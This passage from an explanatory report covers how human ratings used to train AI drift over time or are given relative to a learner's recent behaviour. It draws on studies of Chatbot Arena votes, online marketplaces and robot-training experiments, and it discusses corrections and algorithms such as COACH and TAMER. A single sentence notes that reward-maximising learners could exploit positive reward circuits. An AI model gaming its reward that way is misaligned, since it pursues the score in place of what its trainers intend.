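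A simpler task, in which three annotators only said whether they agreed with a shopper's rating, gave clearer results. They agreed with 42% of a balanced set of 2,000 ratings, mostly accepting the high ones and rejecting the low ones. Shoppers gave a single star to one title, for bean seeds, that the experts had rated 4.66. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that shoppers may have been rating the picture, the product or the whole transaction. A low rating can therefore be a sincere complaint about something the learner didn't do.

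They then tried to use this data to improve a translation system. The table gives the system's BLEU score, which measures similarity to a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Starting system | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| Randomised ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| All the rated translations, treated as correct | 34.47 |
| Only translations with five stars, treated as correct | 34.35 |
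| A random selection of the same size, treated as correct | 34.16 |

Using the stars as rewards worked no better than using random numbers. Training on the old translations as if they were correct helped a great deal, but choosing the ones with five stars was not significantly better than choosing at random. The system had never been trained on product titles before, and training on some improved it, whatever their ratings.

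Generosity probably wasn't the main cause. Generous ratings did little harm in Nguyen and colleagues' simulation, but those ratings still rose and fell with quality, while the shoppers' ratings barely did. A reward model that Kreutzer and colleagues trained on the shoppers' ratings could hardly predict the stars for new titles (a correlation of 0.12), although the same kind of model predicted BLEU scores well (0.88).

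The same shoppers did provide a useful signal through their searches and clicks, without being asked for ratings. If someone searches in Spanish for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicks on a translated title, the search shows which words that shopper uses for the product. The system had translated "lock" as "cerradura", which also means a lock but isn't the word the shopper typed. Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the system for each translated word that matched the search.

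Filtering removed searches that were the same in both languages, and those where more than 90% of the translated search words were missing from the title, which suggested that the search or its translation had gone wrong. This left 164,065 records, 15% of the original number.

The system reached a BLEU score of 34.52 with these rewards and 34.39 when trained on the same titles without them, so exposure to product titles again accounts for nearly all of the gain. The clicks had more effect on the wording, raising the share of search words that appeared in the translated titles from 63% to 68%. Some improvement was expected, because the training rewarded something close to this share.

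## Ratings that drift while the behaviour stays the same

A rater's thresholds may drift because people judge what they get against what they have come to expect. A simple formula shows how this could work:

score = q + w(q − E)

Here q is the quality of the behaviour and E is the quality the rater has come to expect. The weight w sets how much a pleasant surprise adds to the score and how much a disappointment takes away. After each experience, E moves towards q. The formula and the numbers below are only an illustration.

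Suppose the household robot's quality is always 3, w is 0.5, and E closes half of the remaining gap after each round.

| Round | E, high hopes | Score | E, low hopes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 2.88 | 2.75 | 3.13 |

A rater who expected too much of the robot gives rising scores, and one who expected too little gives falling scores. Both scores approach 3, but only because the raters' only experience is with this robot. If better robots elsewhere lead a rater to expect a 4, the score falls to 2.5 and stays there. The robot's own progress can also raise the rater's expectation, E.

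In the threshold model, a higher E raises every threshold. In this example, the robot needs a quality of 3.67 to earn a 4 if the rater expects a 3, and a quality of 4 if the rater expects a 4.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, draw on two versions of this idea from psychology. In Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, from 1964, people judge a stimulus against a reference (E in the formula) that pools everything similar they have experienced. In Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, from 1965, the label depends on where the stimulus lies between the worst and the best, and on how many of the others it beats.

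Suppose a rater has seen five answers with qualities 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The answer of quality 3 is halfway between the worst and the best, and it beats two of the other four. If the qualities are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 5 instead, the same answer is still halfway between the worst and the best but beats only one of the other four. If the rater gives equal weight to position between the extremes and the share of other answers beaten, this answer's rating on a five-point scale falls from 3 to 2.5.

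When Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people fewer and fewer blue dots, people started to call dots blue that they had not called blue before. Someone who checks a chatbot's answers for serious faults might similarly begin to flag milder faults when serious ones become rare.

### Raters who find the job easier

Ratings can also drift because of practice. O'Connor and Cheema (2018), in *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, found that people give higher ratings the longer they have been rating. They started with 5,511 scores from the three regular judges of *Dancing with the Stars*, an American television show that pairs celebrities with professional dancers. The judges' average scores rose over 20 seasons.

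The dancing may also have improved, but the scores still rose after O'Connor and Cheema allowed for the professional partners' experience. Better dancing should also have raised the guest judges' scores. The University of Virginia's *From Amazon to ‘Dancing with the Stars,’ Judges’ Ratings Rise Over Time* reports that those scores showed no upward trend, although a small rise would have been harder to detect among judges who appeared only occasionally.

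O'Connor and Cheema found the same pattern in the grades from 991 course sections at a large American university. When the same instructor taught a course about 20 times, the average grade rose from a B+ to an A−. On the usual American scale, that is a rise from 3.3 to 3.7, or about 0.02 points each time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make* reports that better teaching, better students and general grade inflation did not account for the increase.

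The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with short stories. Each of 168 participants read and rated one story a day, ten in all, over two weeks. The stories came in random order, so the later ones were no better on average than the earlier ones. Participants still tended to rate each story more favourably than the one before. They said rating had become easier, quicker and more enjoyable, but they didn't believe their ratings had gone up.

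O'Connor and Cheema think people mistake the ease of judging for a quality of the thing they judge. A practised judge reaches a verdict on a dance with less effort and concludes that the dance is good. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that ratings rise. It comes from a mediation analysis, which relies partly on the association between how easy people found the task and how highly they rated the stories. People who happened to like a story may also have found it easier to judge.

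Ease and expectations lead to different predictions. If ratings drift because rating gets easier, they should rise with the number of things a person has rated, whatever that person expected at the start. If they drift because expectations change, they can move in either direction and should stop moving once expectations match reality. O'Connor describes the rise as roughly linear in all the studies, which fits the ease explanation better, though practice presumably stops making a task easier at some point.

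The two accounts also differ for new raters. Someone who has never rated anything will find the task hard, so under the ease account their ratings should be as low as other beginners' were. But their expectations may already be high from using other systems.

If ease affects people who rate chatbots, their ratings will rise as they gain experience, even if the chatbot stays the same. Showing the answers in random order doesn't prevent this, but it does keep a comparison between two chatbots fair if each annotator rates both over the same period, because the rise then affects both equally. O'Connor suggests telling raters about the effect and giving them an explicit standard.

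### When a low score does more damage

Raters may also become more generous because a low score now does more harm. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied an online labour market where employers rate freelancers from one to five stars. The average score rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Scores also rose in four other online marketplaces.

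Filippas and colleagues looked for other signs of employer satisfaction to find out whether the freelancers had improved. In June 2014 the platform began asking employers for a private score from 0 to 10, which it promised not to show to freelancers or other employers. Over the following months the private scores fell while the public scores for the same contracts rose. Of the employers who had said, in answer to an earlier private question, that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28% had publicly given more than four stars.

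Filippas and colleagues used written reviews to study a longer period. They trained a model to predict the number of stars from the wording of early reviews, then applied it to later ones. Between 2006 and 2016, actual scores rose by 0.90 stars while predicted scores rose by 0.29, so the researchers attributed about two thirds of the rise to lower standards. Employers who described work as "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

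The estimated share of the rise due to lower standards depends on the analysis. An earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put it at no less than 35% to 45%, while the summary of the article published in 2022 attributes "much" of the rise to inflation. Standards fell in every version of the analysis. Garg and Johari (2018), who tested redesigned scale labels in the same market for *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, similarly suspect that the top score has become normal for an average experience.

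Filippas and colleagues explain the rise as a spiral. When most freelancers have nearly five stars, a score of 3 reduces a freelancer's future work more than it did when scores were mixed. Employers who don't want to cause that harm give fewer 3s, which makes each remaining 3 more damaging.

They were able to test this when the platform began publishing each freelancer's average private score in March 2015. It updated the average only after five new ratings so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which. The scores started to rise immediately, while the tone of the written reviews hardly changed. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation, so they probably inflated the scores to avoid hurting the freelancers' prospects.

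This spiral should be weak when people rate AI systems, so the method is more useful here than the explanation of the cause. A developer with a second measure that drifts less than the star ratings can estimate how much of a rise in those ratings comes from changing standards.

### A month with the same chatbot

Freelancers and dancers change from year to year, so a better test would have people rate the same unchanged AI system many times. There is little evidence of this kind, and it does not show that familiarity generally raises ratings.

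Yu and colleagues had workers rate the same robot clips in two rounds. Workers who became more favourable in the second round outnumbered those who became less favourable. If each worker had been equally likely to shift either way, a split that uneven would arise less than 2% of the time. However, the two rounds together took only half an hour, so the result is weak evidence about drift over months of use.

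*Persistence of the uncanny valley* (Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 58 people each interacted three times with either an android that closely resembled a man or a robot that looked like a machine. Participants had to persuade a friendly or unfriendly robot to give them a job. Both robots seemed less eerie with repeated interaction, but how much people liked the robot depended mainly on its attitude towards them.

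The largest study found that ratings moved in both directions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, with replies ranging from cold and formal to warm and friendship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of about 2,000 people in Britain to one version, which stayed fixed. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and after each conversation they rated how engaging it was from 0 to 100.

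In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points higher than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by an average of 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19.

The expectation formula gives this pattern if both groups started out expecting a chatbot somewhere between the warm and cold ones. The warm chatbot would then have been a pleasant surprise and the cold one a disappointment, until each group got used to what it had. Under this assumption, the first gap is (1 + w) times the true difference in quality, and the gap after full adjustment equals the true difference. A fall from 11 points to 4 would require a w of 1.75, so surprise would have counted for more than quality in the first ratings. Other explanations are possible, because the conversations changed even though the chatbot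 didn't. For example, people may have run out of things to tell the warm chatbot.

By contrast, people rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, and the difference between them did not change significantly over the month. The topic mattered more. Helpfulness ratings for emotional conversations fell by 0.28 points per session relative to those for political ones.

A developer who collected ratings only after the first conversation would therefore overestimate how much people enjoy a warm chatbot a month later. Kirk and colleagues point out that most preference data for training comes from single interactions.

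### Harsher votes on unchanged chatbots

The strongest evidence of falling ratings comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two models side by side, and votes that one is better, that they are tied or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Many models on the site never change. Some are dated versions that a company promises to keep as they are, and others have published weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Chen and colleagues selected the 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, in which each model was of one of these two kinds. They then measured how votes changed over time within each pair of models, so that the arrival of stronger or weaker models would not distort the result.

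On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad". For the same pair of models, this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. Most pairs were on the site for only part of the period, so the trend combines many shorter records. But 14 pairs received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all 14, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

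People could still tell better answers from worse ones. When voters chose a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, and this share had a trend of 0.00 points a month. Over the same months, "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by about 14 points. Voters increasingly rejected both answers where they would previously have picked a winner, while ties stayed equally common.

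The ranking was less stable in 2023, when there were far fewer votes. The stronger model's share of wins fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, then recovered about half of that. The claim that comparisons don't drift therefore depends on the 2024 data.

### Whether the voters changed

A rise in "both are bad" votes could have causes other than pickier voters. People may have asked harder questions, the companies may have run the same models with different settings, or changes to the website may have made people more likely to click the button. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in ways that should remove each of these effects.

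| Votes or comparison | Monthly rise in "both are bad" votes, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Allowing for each prompt's language, content and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Only dated models from OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.41 |
| Only models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Only changes between updates to the web page | 1.03 |
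| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter and same pair of models | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The last three rows concern the voters. Earlier research on online shopping attributed falling ratings to a change in who was rating. People who buy a product first tend to like it more than those who buy it later, so ratings can fall without any individual becoming stricter. On Chatbot Arena, however, the same voters became harsher over time, even about the same two models. Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, as we would expect if they had already got used to better chatbots elsewhere.

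More experienced voters were also harsher. In the same calendar month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers. O'Connor and Cheema found the opposite among judges and teachers, but frequent Arena voters may have been stricter to begin with. If easier judging made Arena voters more generous, something else outweighed that effect.

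A single encounter with a strong model didn't make the next vote harsher. This fits Helson's theory, in which the reference point pools many experiences, so one more hardly moves it. If rising expectations are the cause of the drift, they probably built up over weeks or months of using better systems.

The site identifies voters by network address, which weakens the evidence about individuals. Everyone in a household or an office may share one address, and one person may vote from several, so some of the "same voters" in the table are probably different people. The 2.30 is also the least precise of the voter figures, since it comes from only 11,642 votes.

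Changes in the prompts remain the hardest cause to rule out, because the records contain labels for each prompt but not its text. A regular visitor may learn to ask questions that expose a chatbot's weaknesses, in ways that the labels miss. A model that was frozen in 2023 also has no information about 2024, so it will fail more often as people ask about recent events. Lower ratings would then reflect a real loss of usefulness, shared by all the older models. By one standard calculation, selection on unmeasured features of the prompts would have to be 36 times as strong as selection on the measured ones to explain the whole trend. That figure falls to 2.7 under the least favourable assumption that Chen and colleagues tabulate.

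Even if the ratings fell because the voters changed, the votes don't show how they changed. They may have raised the quality they require, or begun to read more closely and notice more mistakes. Either would lower the ratings of an unchanged system. The voters also chose to spend their time comparing chatbots, so their standards may have risen faster than other people's. The records end in August 2024, so they don't show whether standards have kept rising with the much stronger models released since.

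"Both are bad" is a yes-or-no verdict on two answers, so it doesn't directly show how star ratings would change, but the threshold model allows a rough conversion. In that model, the rise in these verdicts from 15.5% to 23.3% over a little more than five months means that the threshold for an acceptable answer rose by 0.29 standard deviations. If all of a five-star rater's thresholds rose by the same amount, the average rating for the robot's handling of the cup in the report's first example would fall from 3.48 to 3.21, and the chance of a rating of at least 4 would fall from 50% to 39%. At this pace, the average would take about ten months to drop by half a star.

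### Measuring drift with frozen references

The drift was similar across models, which makes it possible to correct. Chen and colleagues had enough votes to study 18 unchanged models individually. "Both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. A company that tracked only its own model would have concluded that the model was getting worse.

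To correct one model's record, Chen and colleagues left out every pair that included it and measured how votes on the remaining unchanged pairs shifted each month. They then subtracted that shift from the votes on the model's own pairs. For example, if "both are bad" votes rise from 15% in January to 22% in May on the model's pairs, and by 6 points on the other unchanged pairs, the corrected rise is 1 point.

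After this correction, the average trend for the 18 models fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. Each model's correction used only other models' pairs, so the smaller trend cannot be explained by fitting the correction to that model's own record.

The correction removes anything that affects all the models, whatever its source. If people ask harder questions in May, the reference pairs will do worse too, and the subtraction will remove that effect along with any change in standards. This helps someone who wants to know whether a particular model has changed, but a successful correction shows only that the drift was shared, not that the voters caused it. Rating the same saved answers to the same prompts in each period would also keep the questions constant.

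### Two batches that should have matched

Drift does the most harm when a developer stores ratings from different periods and trains one reward model on all of them. Suppose 1,000 answers from January have an average rating of 3.0 and 1,000 from June average 3.5. The answers are equally good, but the raters have become more generous. A spring update also made the chatbot use more bullet points, so they appear in 20% of the January answers and 80% of the June ones.

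In the pooled data, 200 of the answers with bullet points come from January and 800 from June, and their average rating is 3.4. The answers without them average 3.1. A reward model that is given the text but not the date will therefore learn to score answers with bullet points 0.3 of a star higher. If no January answers had them and all the June answers did, the difference would be the full 0.5. The same error affects every other feature that became more common in June, such as a new greeting or longer sentences.

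A chatbot trained on this reward model will use even more bullet points. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, but this doesn't help, because an answer with bullet points still scores 0.3 higher than an equally good answer without them. If developers rate the new answers and add them to the pool while ratings are still rising, the extra reward for the newest habits can grow again.

Falling ratings cause the opposite error, which can hide real progress. Suppose none of the January answers cite sources but all the June answers do, which improves them by 0.3 stars. If raters have meanwhile become 0.5 stars stricter, the June answers will average 2.8 against January's 3.0, and the reward model will learn that citing sources makes an answer worse.

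One remedy is to include the date in the reward model's training data. In the bullet-point example, answers with and without bullet points get the same average rating within each month, so a reward model that accounts for the month will give bullet points no credit. This fails if every June answer has them, because the model then can't separate the effect of the month from that of the bullet points.

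Developers could subtract each month's average rating from that month's ratings. This removes the drift, but also any real difference in average quality between months. Frozen references, which are old answers that raters score again later, avoid this problem. If a sample of January answers averaged 3.0 in January and the same answers average 3.5 when raters score them again in June, the drift is 0.5, and developers can subtract 0.5 from the June ratings.

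Developers can instead add 0.5 to the January ratings, which puts all the ratings on June's standard. Either correction works equally well for a reward model, since only the differences between answers matter. The choice matters more when developers use a fixed cut-off, such as training only on answers with at least four stars. Chen and colleagues point out that users' needs may really have grown. In that case, a company that wants to satisfy current users should apply the current standard to the whole dataset rather than mix it with the old one.

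A learner that uses each rating once, as a reward, and then discards it is much less affected by drift. A drift of half a star over five months is about 0.003 of a star a day, which is slow enough that a baseline following the recent average will adjust to it.

### Why a rising average doesn't show improvement

A company may report that its chatbot's average rating rose from 4.1 to 4.4 in a year. The answers may have improved, but the same rise could come from raters who found the job easier, users who switched from another product with low expectations, or a shift towards subjects that people rate more generously. Readers can't tell from the average alone how much each of these contributed.

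A flat average doesn't show that nothing has improved, either. Voters on Chatbot Arena chose "both are bad" 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% of the time in August 2024. But judging by the votes on which answer was better, an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against an average model from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. On unchanged pairs, the share of "both are bad" votes was 17.8 percentage points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023. Subtracting this from 20.6% suggests that voters would have rejected only about 3% of the later pairs by the earlier standard. This estimate is rough because it applies the same shift to every pair and because August 2024 included an unexplained jump in these votes.

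## Ratings given relative to the learner's recent behaviour

Ratings can also change because the learner changes. A rater may compare the learner with its own recent behaviour, not with other systems, so a rating given during training may mean "better than before" rather than "good". For example, someone teaching a household robot might praise it for leaving a cup on the counter if it used to drop cups on the floor. Once the robot regularly puts cups in the cupboard, the same person may scold it for using the counter.

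### One step, three ratings

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this idea by asking Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares. They told each worker the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog made a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

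In fact the dog followed a script. It behaved as described for two episodes, and in the third it always took the detour. Participants rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels that included a mild electric shock, scolding, praise and treats. The table shows their ratings for the dog's first step in the third episode, which was the same step for every participant.

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating | Median rating |
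|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The ratings for the previously bad dog differed significantly from those in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Everyone rated the same step at the same point in the session, so neither the step nor tiredness can explain the difference. At least in this task, people did not give each action a fixed rating.

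Three short episodes cannot show whether ratings follow a learner's gradual progress over a long training period. Participants had also read a description of the dog's ability, which may have influenced their ratings as much as its behaviour did. The result also does not show that they were using a teaching technique, because a passable step may look better after a bad one.

The middle row also fits poorly with the idea that people rate only change. The alright dog was repeating its earlier behaviour, so on that view its step should have been rated about zero. Perhaps participants were punishing a lack of progress, or comparing the detour with the best route.

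### The advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such ratings resemble a quantity called the advantage. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward a learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. Let V(s) be the average of these values over all the actions, weighted by how often the policy chooses each one. The advantage of an action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

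Suppose the robot can drop the cup (value 0), leave it on the counter (5) or put it in the cupboard (10). The advantage of each action depends on what the robot usually does.

| The robot's usual behaviour | Drop | Counter | Cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always drops the cup | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Does each a third of the time | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Almost always uses the cupboard | −10 | −5 | 0 |

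A trainer whose robot usually drops cups will praise it for putting one on the counter, but a trainer whose robot usually uses the cupboard will criticise it for doing the same. Trainers also praise the robot less for using the cupboard as it does so more often. Suppose the cupboard scores 10 and a drop scores 0. If the robot uses the cupboard with probability p and otherwise drops the cup, its expected score V is 10p, so the cupboard's advantage is 10(1 − p). That is 9 when p is 10%, 5 when p is 50%, 1 when p is 90%, and 0 when p is 100%.

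Fading praise gives the trainer less to do as the robot improves, and lets the trainer stop rating it without announcing that training is over. Praising the counter first and criticising it later also guides the robot towards the cupboard when finding it by chance would take too long.

If people rated purely by advantage, a learner's average rating would always be zero, because V is the average of the action values. In the second row, for example, −5, 0 and +5 cancel out. The average would be the same for a beginner and an expert, so nobody could use it to measure progress.

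Real trainers don't behave exactly like this, since most trainers in the earlier experiments gave far more praise than criticism. Some of the extra praise could come from trainers adjusting their standards slowly, because a trainer who compares an improving robot with what it did ten minutes ago will usually find it better.

### How COACH learns from relative ratings

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this interpretation, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Many reinforcement learning algorithms pair an actor, which is the policy, with a critic, which estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. COACH has no critic and uses the trainer's ratings instead. After a rating f of action a in situation s, it changes the policy's settings θ by

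Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

Here α sets the size of the change, and ∇π/π equals ∇ log π. This is the policy gradient update from the discussion of generous ratings, except that the trainer has already subtracted the baseline. When the trainer gives no feedback, the policy doesn't change. Dividing by the action's probability gives more weight to ratings of rare actions, which compensates for how few there are.

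The algorithm converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the average rating for each action equals Q(s, a) minus any amount that is the same for every action in that situation. Praise therefore doesn't have to fade to zero. A trainer who subtracts only half of V(s) still moves the policy in the right direction on average, although learning may be more erratic.

The formula assumes that the algorithm knows which action each rating refers to. MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, while people take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react to what they see. Their real-time version repeats these steps:

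1. The robot chooses an action according to its policy and carries it out.
2. The algorithm adds up any ratings that have arrived since the previous step. The total is f.
3. It takes the action from d steps earlier, which the trainer was probably reacting to. On the TurtleBot d was 6, or 0.198 seconds.
4. It updates a trace, e, which is a fading record of recent actions. It multiplies the old trace by a number λ, slightly below 1, and adds ∇π/π for the action from step 3.
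5. It changes the policy's settings by α f e, so the rating affects all the actions in the trace, and the latest ones most.

λ determines how much credit a rating gives to earlier actions. At λ = 0.95, an action one second older than the one in step 3 gets about 21% as much credit. At λ = 0.9999, an action two minutes older still gets about 70%. The trainer used λ = 0.95 for ratings of +1 and −1, and λ = 0.9999 for a special rating of +4 that rewarded a whole sequence.

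The TurtleBot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. One was following a ball, and another was approaching the ball when it was far away but backing off when it was near. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately gave less praise over time, so the case study doesn't show how well COACH works with people who don't know the algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to deep neural networks.

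### How faint praise can make TAMER unlearn

TAMER treats ratings as a fixed function of behaviour. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) describe how TAMER learns to predict the rating of each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest prediction. After each rating, it moves its prediction for that action part of the way towards the rating received. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains that this approach assumes the trainer has an ideal policy in mind and judges actions by it, whatever the learner currently does.

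Fading praise breaks this assumption. Suppose TAMER predicts a rating of 10 for using the cupboard and 5 for using the counter. Using the cupboard has become routine, so the trainer now rates it only 1. If each rating closes 30% of the gap between the prediction and the rating, the prediction for the cupboard falls to 7.3, then 5.4, then 4.1. The prediction for the counter stays at 5 because the robot hasn't used it lately and so has received no new ratings for it. The robot therefore goes back to the counter, even though its last three ratings for using the cupboard were positive.

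MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on the TurtleBot. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it moved forward. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still.

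The researchers designed this case to make TAMER fail, but they also saw it forget earlier training when they taught it the five behaviours. It learned the three simpler ones and failed at the two that combined several parts. One of those failures had another cause. The trainer used the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder and then rewarded the whole sequence, but TAMER cannot assign credit that far back.

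The standard version of TAMER makes no update when there is no rating, so silence does not cause unlearning. A trainer who stops rating is therefore safer than one who continues with faint praise. The trainer can also reverse the damage by criticising the robot when it returns to the counter, until the prediction for the counter drops below the one for the cupboard, but this means teaching the same lesson twice.

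In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) wrote that trainers expect more as the learner's performance improves, and recommended giving more weight to recent ratings. A year later they still described this as a conjecture they had not tested.

Weighting recent ratings more heavily helps when an action that used to earn praise now earns criticism. Suppose the counter has had ten ratings of +5 and now gets −5 each time. A plain average takes ten of the new ratings to reach zero, while the 30% rule falls just below zero after two. But the same rule makes faint praise riskier because it lowers the prediction faster. If the cupboard's ten earlier ratings were all 10, three ratings of 1 would bring its prediction below the counter's 5 under the 30% rule, compared with 13 under a plain average. Recent ratings can update the prediction only for actions that the robot still takes.

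### Tired trainers

Researchers had noticed before the virtual-dog experiment that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves. Trainers may be rating relative to the learner's policy, but they may also get tired or see nothing left to correct.

Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents* (2012), report two experiments that help separate these explanations. In one, people taught a learner to play Tetris, and the researchers made the learner choose worse moves whenever feedback became less frequent. These trainers gave more feedback overall than trainers whose learners did not do this. Fatigue alone cannot explain that result, but it doesn't show that people rate relative to the policy either, because someone with a fixed standard who responds mainly to mistakes would also give more feedback when the learner played worse.

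In the other experiment, 27 people knew that the learner would learn from their feedback, and 30 believed they were critiquing a recording. The researchers mainly expected the first group to give much less feedback once the learner played reasonably well. But what people believed made little difference to how often they gave feedback or how well the learner played. The experiment therefore gave little evidence that people reduce feedback as a deliberate teaching technique.

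### Praise that fades only partly

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports longer experiments that Ho and Littman, who also worked on the virtual-dog study, helped run. In one, 41 people trained a virtual dog to follow a path to a house over 13 "game days". The dog again followed a script. It improved over the first four days and then performed perfectly for seven. On day 12 it started along the path correctly, then turned back through the garden.

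Participants rated each step from −1 to 1, where 0.5 stood for "Good dog!" and 1 for a few treats. Praise for correct steps before the final one fell by an average of 0.047 a day, but it was still 0.43 on day 12. In a shorter version with two perfect days, praise also fell, by 0.034 a day, and averaged 0.65 on the last day.

A trainer who rated the dog only against its recent behaviour would have given almost no praise by day 12, and one who used fixed ratings would not have reduced praise. Participants had noticed the dog's progress, since their estimates of its ability correlated strongly (0.93) with its true ability while it was improving. The simplest explanation is that ratings combine a fixed part with a relative part. Boredom could explain some of the decline, because praise kept falling after the dog stopped improving.

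Ho and colleagues prefer a third interpretation, in which a reward is a message that an action is correct. They built learners that compare many possible target behaviours and favour those that best explain the teacher's feedback. People trained these learners more successfully than learners designed to maximise total reward, which could exploit positive circuits. In its simplest form, though, this interpretation does not explain why people praised a bad dog for taking a detour, since the detour was still the wrong route.

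### Raters who aren't teaching

People also rate by comparison when they only watch. In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) recruited 900 people for six experiments. Each person watched two recordings of AI systems playing Atari games and rated each from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). In all three games tested, people rated a moderately good player higher if they had just seen a weak one, and lower if they had just seen a strong one.

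The comparison group rated the moderate player first, while the others rated it second. This difference in order alone can't explain the result, because the ratings moved in both directions. In *Pong*, Ramesh and colleagues found the effect for players recorded 40% and 60% of the way through training, but not for one recorded at 80%.

This supports the claim that ratings are relative but weakens the claim that they measure the advantage. If any recent example can shift a rating, the reference point may not be the learner's policy. Someone who trains one robot all afternoon sees little besides that robot's behaviour, so their recent examples closely reflect its policy. An annotator who rates single answers from several chatbots may not know how any of them usually behaves, so they may compare each answer with the previous one.

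In a study with a physical robot, people seemed to rate by a much more fixed standard. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), asked 36 people to rate a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game in which the player looks for three cards that together satisfy certain rules. They fitted a formula to each person's ratings, based on how many of the chosen cards belonged to the solution and how many rules the choice satisfied. On average, the formula explained 84% of the variation in a person's ratings without using the robot's earlier attempts.

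However, the study did not test relative ratings. On most boards the robot's attempts got steadily better, so rating improvement would have produced much the same scores as rating quality. Participants also knew that the robot would not learn from their scores until later, which gave them less reason to guide it step by step.

### When the algorithm assumes the wrong interpretation

Treating relative ratings as if they shared a fixed standard can teach a learner the wrong order of preference. Putting a cup on the counter got +5 early on, when the robot usually dropped cups, and putting one in the cupboard got mostly 0 later, when that had become routine. If most counter ratings are early and most cupboard ratings are late, a reward model trained on all of them will score the counter higher. Pooling January's and June's ratings causes a similar error, but here the cause is the robot's own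 progress, and the error can arise within one afternoon.

Ramesh and colleagues simulated trainers who underrated an AI system's actions because of its past performance. Their learning algorithm treated the ratings as ordinary rewards, and performance in Atari games fell by up to 98%. The size of the drop depends on how strongly the simulated trainers marked actions down, so it doesn't show how much harm real trainers would do.

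*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by comparing ratings only within short windows, when the trainer's standard has probably changed little. It turns each pair of ratings into a preference for the higher-rated behaviour, allows for differences too small to matter, and trains a reward model on the results. An early rating for the counter would therefore not be compared with a late one for the cupboard.

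This remedy is less complete if people rate by advantage, because an advantage depends on the situation as well as the time. A robot may earn +5 for an unusually good recovery when it catches a slipping cup, then 0 a minute later for a routine delivery. Someone comparing the two ratings would conclude that nearly dropping the cup was better than delivering it without trouble.

The opposite mistake, treating fixed ratings as relative, does less harm. If a trainer always gives the cupboard 10 and the counter 5, COACH still moves the policy towards the cupboard on average. Any constant in the ratings adds noise to the updates, but a baseline can reduce it. COACH's assumption that ratings are relative is therefore safer when developers don't know how their trainers rate.

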